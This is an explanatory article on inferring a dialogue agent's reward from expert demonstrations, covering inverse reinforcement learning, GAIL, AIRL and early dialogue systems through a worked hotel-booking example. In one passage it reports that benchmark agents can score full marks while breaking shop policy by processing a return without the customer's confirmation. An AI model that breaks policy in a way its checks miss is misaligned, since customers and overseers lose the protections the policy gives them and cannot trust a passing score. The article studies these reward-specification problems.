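# Learning a dialogue agent's goal from expert demonstrations, and its limits for learning human values

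## What it means to learn a goal from expert demonstrations

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person, often to complete a task such as finding a restaurant or changing a flight. Developers commonly train these programs by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out replies, receives a score for each one, and adjusts itself to score higher. Someone has to supply the rule that assigns the scores, called the reward function, and this is difficult to do for conversation.

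Instead of writing a reward function by hand, we can infer one from people who already do the job well. A company may hold thousands of recorded conversations between skilled booking clerks and their customers. Each recording is a demonstration, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses these demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain them. The program then trains on the inferred reward.

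### The trouble with hand-written rewards

The usual reward formula for a booking system subtracts a few points for each turn of the conversation and adds a large bonus if the conversation succeeds. For example, in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone guide to Cambridge restaurants with a reward that gave 20 points for success and subtracted one point per turn.

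A simulated dialogue in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) shows that such a formula leaves out the user's annoyance. The system asks when the user wants to travel, gets an answer, and asks the same question again. The user objects ("You already knew that!"), then names a destination and learns that no result matches. The system loses one point for each of the first three turns and earns 20 for the last, for a total of 17. Without the repeated question, the total would be 18.

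The size of the bonus also matters more than it seems to. Suppose a customer has given a hotel-booking agent a city, dates and a price range, and a suitable room is free. The agent can CONFIRM, by reading the details back and asking for a yes, or it can BOOK at once. A human expert who met this situation 100 times confirmed 80 times and booked at once 20 times.

Suppose that confirming adds exactly one turn. Under the formula of Su and colleagues, CONFIRM is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or five percentage points. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) gave its comparison systems 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. This makes success worth 120 points more than failure, so the threshold drops to 1/120, or less than one percentage point. Both sets of numbers look reasonable, but if confirming raises the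 chance of success by three percentage points, the agent should BOOK under the first formula and CONFIRM under the second.

"Success" also has to be defined, and its definition depends on what the customer wanted. In an example from Su and colleagues, a user is told to get the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant but forgets to ask for the address. An automatic check against the instructions rates the call a failure, while the user rates it a success. Calls from real customers usually have no instructions to check against. Customers also change their minds. In a dialogue from Takanobu and colleagues, a customer asks for a cheap five-star hotel, hears that none exists, and settles on four stars with parking. An agent that tried to finish quickly might have booked the three-star alternative before the customer settled on this.

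Newer test suites for language-model agents still have this problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores a customer-service conversation 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) likewise requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes any booking.

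A designer could add points for confirming, but would then have to decide when confirmation is worth having. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a correction for the opposite fault, where an agent asks for confirmation again after the customer has approved. Singh, Litman and colleagues built NJFun, a telephone guide to activities in New Jersey. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011), they reported "genuine and spirited debate" among designers about when confirmation is worth having, and noted that some users enjoy frequent confirmation even when it is unnecessary.

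### Dialogue as a decision process

Before an agent can train on any reward, engineers have to describe the conversation as a series of choices. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- The state is the information on which the agent acts, such as what the customer has asked for so far.
- An action is what the agent does in that state, here CONFIRM or BOOK.
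- A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert's observed policy in the hotel case is 0.8 for CONFIRM and 0.2 for BOOK.
- The reward is the number that the reward function assigns to an action in a state.
- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.
- The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the whole conversation.

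For a dialogue of T turns, Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, write the return as

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rₜ₋₁, where the last term is the reward of the final turn.

With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 20 that arrives ten turns later counts for about 7 now. With γ = 1, it counts in full. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so an action like CONFIRM, which loses a point immediately, can still be the right one if it makes the bonus more likely.

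Researchers have used two main ways to cast dialogue in this form, which differ in the size of an action. Booking systems traditionally used one action per dialogue act, a compact code for what an utterance does. Takanobu and colleagues write an act as a domain, an intent, a slot and a value, for instance "restaurant, inform, food, Italian", where a slot is a piece of information the system tracks. Casanueva and colleagues allow five general actions plus three for each slot: request it, confirm it, or offer a selection. Because speech recognisers make errors, their state is a probability distribution over what the user may have meant. Even NJFun, a small system of this type, had 2⁴² possible policies, more than four trillion.

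A language model takes one action per token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, define the state as all the text so far and the action as the next token. If the text so far is "The color of the sky", the action "is" produces "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. The only randomness in these steps comes from the model's choice of token, but the user's reply adds randomness from outside the model. For longer conversations, some researchers therefore treat a whole reply as one action, as in the sequence-level formulation that *SeeUPO* (2026) presents alongside the token-level one. *ATPO* (2026), a training method for medical consultations, combines the two by treating each token as a small action within the larger action of replying.

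Whether we treat dialogue acts or tokens as actions affects what a demonstration can be evidence of. CONFIRM is a single dialogue act, and 80 of them are easy to count. Written out, it is a string of perhaps twenty tokens, and very many different strings express the same CONFIRM. Inferring the goal from tokens therefore requires explaining the expert's wording as well as the expert's decision.

### Copying, inferring and comparing

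Text generation defines the states, actions and transitions of the token-level process, but not the reward. Developers fill this gap with human data, which they use in three ways.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) copies the expert's answers without inferring a reward, an approach with the older name behavioural cloning. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes how the training splits each answer into pairs of a state and an action. The question alone is paired with "The", the question plus "The" is paired with "color", and so on. The model learns to give the expert's token a high probability in each state. On the hotel data, SFT would produce an agent that confirms about 80% of the time and books at once about 20% of the time, whether the 20 immediate bookings in the data reflected sound judgement or haste. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and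 Nagpal, 2026) notes that the result contains no explicit objective that developers could inspect, use to choose between candidate replies, or optimise further.

Copying may also go wrong over long sequences. One mistake can put the model in a state that no expert visited, where another mistake is more likely. The 2025 review by Sun and van der Schaar gives a bound on the expected number of mistakes that grows with the square of the number of steps. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the squared term is 100, or a mistake at every step. If the learner can query the expert about the states its own policy reaches, the corresponding term is 1. It is unsettled how far this worst case applies to language models. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite recent work in which copying remained reliable over long tasks, although the guarantee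 assumes that training finds the exact minimum of its loss, which is not achievable for neural networks.

IRL starts from the same recordings and infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. In the hotel case, the choice of model changes what IRL infers. If experts always choose the best available action, an 80–20 split between CONFIRM and BOOK in identical situations is possible only if the two are equally good. If experts choose better actions more often but not always, the same split implies that CONFIRM is better. Developers can then train a policy on the inferred reward or use it to rank candidate replies.

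Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to comparisons. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the difference in data with a student who needs to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is one good answer, a polite apology with a new deadline. The preference data add a worse answer, "Just say you were busy", and record that a person preferred the apology. The reward function r then has to fit many such pairs under the rule

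P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give even odds, and if A's reward is higher by 2, A has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase the fitted reward, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

RLHF learns from the opinions of a judge, who may be unable to do the task, while IRL learns from the behaviour of someone who did it. Which kind of data is cheaper to collect depends on the setting. In their 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar argue that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A year earlier, in *InverseRLignment*, they had stressed the noise and cost of preference labels and pointed to customer-service dialogues as ready-made demonstrations. The two arguments are compatible because demonstrations are cheap where the job produces them anyway and expensive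 where someone must write them for the purpose. The 2025 review also counts RLHF as a form of IRL, since both infer a reward from human data, but in the narrower usage IRL refers only to inference from observed behaviour.

### Three objectives that can come apart

The hotel company has an intended objective, perhaps that customers get the room they want with little bother. The clerk's objective is whatever the clerk was pursuing during those 100 calls. The algorithm produces a learned reward. Any two of these three may differ.

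Call-centre workers respond to how their employers pay them. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, a study that grew out of an incentive redesign at a US bank, models when frontline workers transfer customers to specialists and tests the model in experiments. Participants broadly followed the model's predictions about incentives, and made disproportionately few transfers when monetary penalties applied. Transcripts from such a workplace reflect the penalty scheme as well as the customers' needs. The hotel clerk might confirm bookings 80 times because mistakes reduce a bonus, and skip confirming 20 times to meet an hourly call quota. An algorithm that perfectly recovered this clerk's objective would also recover the quota.

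Experts can also be bad at the task as researchers set it up. In some early experiments, a human "wizard" replaced the dialogue system and chose replies based on a speech recogniser's output. Su and colleagues saw no reason to assume that such a person acts optimally, especially when the recogniser makes many errors. The expert may also be a machine. Wiliński and colleagues took demonstrations from the language model GPT-5.1, for which the "expert's own objective", if the phrase applies at all, is whatever its earlier training produced.

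A better inference algorithm can bring the learned reward closer to the expert's objective, but it doesn't reduce the gap between that objective and the company's. To reduce that gap, the company has to choose its experts carefully, change what it pays them for, or use information from outside the recordings.

### Two reasons to infer a reward

Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and proposed using it to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate point out that for imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the learner behave well, but they must be as faithful as possible when the aim is to find out what someone wants.

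Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized the imitation case. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. Their algorithm may never find the right weights, but its policy still performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by the expert's unknown reward. This is because a policy that matches the expert on every feature earns the same total reward whatever the weights are.

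Suppose the hotel clerk confirms in order to get the customer's approval, but an algorithm infers a reward for asking any question before booking. Both rewards favour CONFIRM in the recorded situations, because no customer had approved yet. The error doesn't matter if a company only wants an agent to replace the clerk in exactly this situation. But if the company treats the reward as evidence of what its customers value, it would conclude that they like questions, and an agent trained on that reward would keep asking customers who had already said yes.

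## How a reward function is computed from demonstrations

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the main inverse reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they choose among them. The hotel clerk's 80–20 split between CONFIRM and BOOK is a small enough example to work through by hand with each algorithm.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

The method in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert always takes a best available action. In its simplest form, it requires the expert's complete policy, the discount factor γ, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It outputs a reward R(s) for each state.

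Let V(s) be the return that the expert can expect from state s onward. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that R has to satisfy. The expert's action a* is optimal in every state if and only if

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and every other action a, where both sums run over the possible next states. In words, the expert's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward of the current state doesn't appear, because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

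Suppose that booking at once gets the customer the right room 90% of the time, and that confirming first raises this to 97% but takes one more turn. Let a right booking be worth r, let everything else be worth 0, and set γ to 0.99. For a clerk who always confirms, the condition becomes

0.99 × 0.97r ≥ 0.90r,

which holds for every r that isn't negative. That includes r = 0. In fact the all-zero reward satisfies the condition for any expert in any task, because it makes every action equally good.

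Among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell therefore preferred those under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In the example, the margin is about 0.06r, so it grows without limit as r grows. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions that deal with this, a ceiling on R and a penalty on its size that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. The algorithm sets r to the ceiling if the penalty is less than 0.06 per unit of r, and to zero if it is more. The demonstrations therefore determine only the reward's sign, and its size depends on the ceiling and penalty the designer chooses.

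However, the recorded clerk did not always confirm. An optimal expert would split 80–20 only between equally good actions. Here that requires 0.96r = 0.90r, so r has to be 0, which would mean the clerk doesn't care whether customers get the right room. Slides from the University of Toronto note that the method relies on an optimal expert and that, in practice, observers usually see only some of the expert's behaviour, not the complete policy.

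### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning works from recordings alone. The designer supplies the features φ, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their weighted sum w·φ. The algorithm computes the feature expectations of each policy π, which are the discounted totals of the features that the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

The expert's feature expectations are averages over the recordings. If the features are "asked for confirmation" and "booked at once", and we look only at the one decision, the clerk's feature expectations are (0.8, 0.2).

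Under the reward w·φ, the expected return of a policy is w·μ(π). Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use this to bound how much the learner can lose. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The bound holds for every such w, including the expert's true weights. The algorithm finds a policy this close to the expert in a loop:

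1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest possible margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, train the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Suppose the loop starts with a policy that always books at once, with feature expectations (0, 1). The best weights are about 0.71 for confirming and −0.71 for booking at once, and under them the clerk scores 1.13 higher than this policy. The best policy for these weights always confirms and has feature expectations (1, 0). In step 2, any weights that favour CONFIRM now give the new policy a higher score than the clerk, and any that favour BOOK give the old one a higher score. The largest margin is therefore zero, which w = 0 achieves, so the loop stops. The agent can match the clerk exactly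 by using the always-confirm policy for 80% of calls and the always-book policy for the rest, but the final weights contain no information about what the clerk wanted.

Gammelli and colleagues explain that such zero weights can result when the expert is not optimal. They describe a remedy called maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006. It chooses w to

minimise ‖w‖² + Cξ, subject to w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + mⱼ − ξ for every policy πⱼ found so far.

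Here mⱼ measures how different πⱼ is from the expert's policy, so the expert must beat very different policies by a larger margin. The slack ξ lets the expert fall short of that margin, and C sets how heavily the shortfall is penalized. If mⱼ is the share of calls on which a policy differs from the clerk's choices, it is 0.8 for always booking and 0.2 for always confirming. With C at 0.75 or more, the solution makes CONFIRM worth 0.6 more than BOOK. If the designer counts the two policies as equally different from the clerk's, the solution is zero again.

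Both methods also depend on the feature list. The bound on the learner's loss does not cover features that the designer left out, such as whether the customer has already approved the booking.

### The maximum-entropy model

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues replaced the optimal expert with one whose choices vary. They still required the model to match the expert's feature expectations. Infinitely many probability distributions over conversations do so, and they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Any other choice would build in regularities that the features don't support. The resulting distribution is

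p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)).

In this formula, τ is a whole conversation, R(τ) is its total reward, and Z, called the partition function, is a sum over every possible conversation. Conversations with equal rewards are equally likely, and a conversation with a reward 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the recordings most probable. For N recorded conversations, the log-likelihood is

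L = R(τ₁) + R(τ₂) + … + R(τ_N) − N log Z.

Raising the reward of the recorded conversations increases the first terms. Raising the reward of every conversation equally gains nothing, because log Z rises by the same amount. With a weighted sum of features as the reward, the gradient of L with respect to the weights, per recording, is

(average features in the expert's conversations) − (average features in the model's conversations).

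A feature's weight therefore rises when the feature appears more often in the expert's behavior than in the model's. Training stops when the two averages are equal, so the algorithm still matches features, as Abbeel and Ng's does.

For a single decision, the model reduces to Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Let c be the value of CONFIRM and b the value of BOOK. At temperature 1,

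P(CONFIRM) = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵇ) and P(BOOK) = eᵇ / (eᶜ + eᵇ).

Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8/0.2 = eᶜ⁻ᵇ, and so

c − b = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Following the gradient gives the same answer. When the difference is 0, the model confirms half the time, and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. When the difference is 1, the model confirms 73% of the time, and the gradient is 0.07. The gradient reaches zero when the difference is 1.39 and is negative beyond that.

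In a longer conversation, the difference of 1.39 includes the value of what happens after each action. If an extra turn subtracts one point, the later benefits of confirming must be worth 2.39 points to leave a difference of 1.39. The difference also depends on the temperature, which sets how much the expert's choices vary. At temperature 2, the same calls imply a difference of 2.77.

The estimated rewards also depend on which actions the model includes, because, as Zeng and colleagues note, it assumes a complete list of the available choices. Suppose the clerk could also have transferred the customer to a colleague but never did. Lowering the reward for transferring then always raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of that reward is minus infinity.

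Customers' replies add a further complication because they are partly random. If we applied the formula for p(τ) to whole conversations without adjustment, it would imply that a clerk who valued happy endings could make customers more agreeable. Gammelli and colleagues include the probability of each new state in the formula. Maximum causal entropy, a later version by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, counts only the variation in the expert's own choices, given what the expert has seen so far.

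The main computational obstacle is the partition function, Z. In the single decision, Z has only two terms, and setting b to 0 gives Z = 4 + 1 = 5. But the language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10¹⁰² possible replies of 20 tokens. *Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) describes an algorithm by Finn, Levine and Abbeel that estimates Z by sampling. It draws conversations τ from a distribution q and takes the average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ).

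The accuracy of this estimate depends on q, the probability with which the sampler draws each action. If it draws CONFIRM and BOOK equally often, each CONFIRM contributes 4/0.5 = 8 and each BOOK contributes 1/0.5 = 2, which average to 5. If it draws CONFIRM only 1% of the time, each CONFIRM contributes 400 and each BOOK about 1. The long-run average is still 5, but a batch of 20 draws will usually contain no CONFIRM, so the estimate of Z will be about 1. If it draws CONFIRM 80% of the time, every draw contributes exactly 5. The ideal sampler is therefore the policy that the reward implies. Finn and colleagues alternated between updating the reward and retraining the sampler to follow it.

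### Keeping track of uncertainty

Ten calls that split 8–2 give the same estimate of ln 4 as a hundred that split 80–20, although they are much weaker evidence. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, takes the amount of evidence into account by giving each candidate reward a probability:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood of the demonstrations if the expert had reward R. Ramachandran and Amir assumed Boltzmann rationality here, with a parameter for how much they trusted the expert to choose well. The second factor, the prior, describes which rewards seemed plausible before the demonstrations.

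In the hotel case, suppose the prior treats all values of the difference between CONFIRM and BOOK as equally likely. After a hundred calls, there is a 95% probability that the difference lies between about 0.9 and 1.9; after ten calls, the range is about 0.1 to 3.5. A company with only ten calls would know that the clerk probably prefers to confirm, but have little idea how strongly. A suitable prior also solves the problem of the transfers that never happened, because it makes very large negative rewards implausible.

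In larger problems the algorithm can't check every reward, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled them. Their procedure starts from some reward, proposes a small change, and works out the optimal behaviour under the changed reward. It then accepts or rejects the change at random, but is more likely to accept changes that make the reward more probable. It outputs the rewards it passes through. An agent that needs a single reward can use their average. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the best policy for the average reward has the highest expected return, given the remaining uncertainty.

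Priors can also fill in rewards for situations the expert never visited. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Koltun and Popović add the log-likelihood of the demonstrations to the log-probability of the reward under a Gaussian process prior. Under this prior, situations with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The method doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of the features.

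Ramachandran and Amir's procedure must solve the decision problem again for each proposed reward, and the feature-matching loop must train a new policy on every round. This much computation is practical when the state is a short list of booking details, but not when it is all the text of the dialogue so far.

### Training against a classifier

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents GAIL, a method for developers who want only a policy, not a reward function. It builds on a result about the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon proved that if IRL can choose any reward function, a policy trained on the chosen function by reinforcement learning has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. A developer can therefore train a policy to match that occupancy measure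 directly, without first computing a reward function.

An exact match would be a mistake with limited data, however, because it would forbid everything that the recordings happen not to contain. GAIL instead reduces a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which it estimates with a classifier called the discriminator. On each round, the algorithm does three things:

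1. The current policy generates new behaviour.
2. The discriminator trains to tell this behaviour from the expert's.
3. The policy trains to produce behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

We can work out what a perfectly trained discriminator would output. Let D(s, a) be its estimate of the probability that a pair of state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, which changes nothing important.) Let p_E and p_π be the frequencies of that pair under the expert and the policy. Training maximises the sum, over all pairs, of

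p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D).

Each pair has its own D, so, as in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), we can maximise this one pair at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p_E / D − p_π / (1 − D) = 0, and hence D* = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. Once the policy matches the expert, p_π equals p_E for every pair, so D* is one half everywhere.

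The table applies this to the hotel decision, using the reward −log(1 − D) that *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives for training the policy.

| How often the policy confirms | D* for CONFIRM | D* for BOOK | Reward for CONFIRM minus reward for BOOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.46 |

The reward pushes the policy from either side towards confirming 80% of the time, as the clerk does. Once the policy reaches that rate, the reward favours neither action, so a new agent couldn't learn which to choose from the final discriminator. Stopping early doesn't help, since a discriminator saved when the policy confirmed 90% of the time would train a new agent to book at once. The reward in GAIL measures how the current policy differs from the expert, so it is useful only for training that policy.

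GAIL imitated experts well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, most of them involving robots, using experts they had trained on the true objective. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. In making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Behavioural cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a robot arm.

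GAIL needs fewer demonstrations but not less practice. It took about as many trials in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning had taken to train the experts. A dialogue agent would practice by having new conversations. The recordings don't include customers' answers to replies that the clerk never gave, so a developer would need real customers or a simulation of them.

### Separating the reward from the policy

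Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator but changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive it. Their method, AIRL, uses

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of the action and f is the function that the discriminator learns. The algorithm already has π, so it inserts that number directly. When the policy matches the expert, D is still one half everywhere, but now this requires exp(f) to equal π. So f ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy. In the hotel case, f is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for CONFIRM and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for BOOK. The difference is ln 4 again.

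AIRL agrees with the maximum-entropy answer because, as Fu and colleagues show, the whole procedure solves the maximum causal entropy problem. AIRL trains its policy on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Maximising this on average means maximising f plus the policy's entropy. AIRL uses samples from the policy to estimate the partition function.

A reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's policy still has limited use, because it favours whatever the expert did, even when the reason for doing it no longer applies. Suppose the hotel installs software that catches booking errors, so that booking at once now succeeds 97% of the time too. A reward of 1.39 for CONFIRM would keep the agent asking for confirmation, whereas a reward for getting the customer the right room would let it stop asking.

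To get a reward of the second kind, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The developer keeps the function g as the reward. The terms in h absorb potential shaping, which moves reward between time steps without changing which policies are better. In theory, f should equal the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. If actions have predictable results and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Comparing this with the formula for f suggests that g is the true reward and h is the value function V, each up to a constant. Fu and colleagues prove this under one further condition on how states connect.

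The AIRL experiments tested whether the learned reward g remains useful when the environment changes. The first used small random decision problems with 16 states, only one of which carried a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when g could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and an agent trained on that advantage did only slightly better than chance after the researchers changed the transition probabilities.

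A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers learned a reward from a healthy robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained it again. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl and scored 130. A policy copied directly from GAIL scored −59 and didn't move forward. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred only partially.

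Restricting g to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. In a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the expert scored 1,811 and AIRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1,840, but the state-only version scored 892.

The proof by Fu and colleagues requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. A dialogue system for bookings that tracks only which details it has collected can meet this requirement. If it mishears an answer, it stays in the same state, so that state can lead either to itself or to the next one, which links the two.

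Token-by-token text generation doesn't satisfy the condition. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so no state can lead in one step both to a text and to a longer version of it. A state-only reward for text can therefore still contain shaping, for example a bonus for early tokens that a later penalty cancels. Customers' unpredictable replies weaken the result further, because f gives only a noisy estimate of the advantage, based on the one reply the customer gave.

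*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) notes that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one. It adds a second objective that penalises the squared difference between the learned and true rewards on the expert's demonstrations. Where the true rewards are unavailable, as they would be for a hotel company that has only recordings, the method sets the weight of this objective to zero, leaving only the adversarial objective.

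## Rewards learned from human conversations, 2010 to 2021

Researchers first inferred rewards from recorded conversations when dialogue systems were chains of separate modules. One module recognised the user's speech, another translated it into dialogue acts, a dialogue manager chose the system's next act, and a generator put that act into words. Only the dialogue manager learned from a reward. Large language models have since replaced these systems, but the older experiments made learned rewards easier to judge, because researchers could check whether a booking was right.

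### People in the place of the system

Paek and Pieraccini suggested in 2008 that inverse reinforcement learning on conversations between people could teach a system to behave like a human operator. Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*, put the idea into practice. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the system can't observe the state directly. Here the hidden part is what the user wants.)

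Their demonstrations came from a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which an expert secretly played the system. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin explain in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (2012) that the expert worked from the speech recogniser's output, errors included. An expert who heard every customer clearly would have little reason to ask for confirmation, so a system with a poor speech recogniser would learn from that expert to confirm too rarely.

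El Asri and colleagues objected that such experiments are expensive, and that for some decisions there are no experts. For example, nobody can say in advance which of two styles of speech callers will respond to better. A year later, in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (2013), they added that speech recognition problems are hard to reproduce when a person plays the system. They preferred to have experts score finished dialogues.

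Computation was also a problem. Takanobu and colleagues describe the 2010 method as a form of linear programming that does not scale well to real applications. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara (2014), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment*, had the same problem even with a faster version of Bayesian IRL. Their data came from 1,250 conversations between players of an educational game about a plastics factory and seven people who played its characters. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara inferred a separate reward for each of the game's twelve dialogues. Sampling for the largest, which had only 432 states, took almost seven days, even after they halved the number of samples.

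They had chosen IRL because the usual reward, which penalizes every turn, didn't suit a game in which players often don't know what to ask and some talk to the characters for fun. But the policies trained on the learned rewards reproduced the experts' choices poorly. Depending on the dialogue, they failed to match 64% to 89% of the recorded choices. The average over the twelve dialogues was 75%, a small improvement on the 83% for policies trained on random rewards. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the learned policy always takes the same action in a given state and people vary.

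### A reward for the whole conversation

Adversarial training avoids the repeated computation that made those methods slow. *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2018) applied it to restaurant search. A discriminator read an entire conversation and estimated the probability that it was a successful conversation conducted by a human agent. The system received this probability as its reward at the end of the conversation.

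The agent first learned to copy 1,612 recorded conversations and then practised with a simulated user. After 6,000 practice conversations, the adversarial reward had raised the success rate by 7.4% over the copied policy. A hand-written reward, which gave a point for each detail the agent got right, raised it by 4.2%. Both did worse than an "oracle" reward, which was based on whether each conversation had succeeded. The adversarial reward also made training less stable, because the discriminator that produced it kept changing while the agent was learning.

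Liu and Lane trained the discriminator for restaurant search on conversations they had already selected as successful by comparing them with the user's stated goal. Some of these conversations came from the copied policy talking to the simulator, not from people. The learned reward depended heavily on the number of labelled successes. With 100 it was useless, and with 250 there was still no clear improvement. Much of the information about the intended objective therefore came from the labels, so the discriminator did not learn the goal from behaviour alone.

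The discriminator also tended to give low scores to good conversations that looked unfamiliar. As the agent improved, it found new ways to succeed, but training treated all its new conversations, including the successful ones, as negative examples. To address this, Liu and Lane let the simulated user give positive feedback in 10% or 20% of conversations and added those conversations to the positive examples. The success rate rose further.

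### Guided Dialog Policy Learning

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't tell an agent which reply was the mistake. Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL), the method of Takanobu and colleagues, scores every turn instead. It has four parts:

- The state tracker records the user's latest act, the system's previous act, what the user has asked for so far, and how many database entries match.
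- The policy is a small neural network that chooses the system's next dialogue acts, of which there may be several in one turn. It works with placeholders instead of actual names and addresses, so it can handle a restaurant it has never seen.
- The reward estimator gives a number to each pair of state and action. It has the same two parts as AIRL, a reward and a shaping term.
- The user simulator starts with a goal, such as a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, and answers the system in dialogue acts.

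Before the main training, the policy briefly learns to copy the human recordings. Each round of training then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a sample of human conversations.
2. The policy holds new conversations with the simulator.
3. The reward estimator changes so as to give higher values to the human state–action pairs and lower values to the policy's.
4. As in AIRL, each of the policy's actions receives the estimator's value minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave it.
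5. The policy trains on these rewards using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update.

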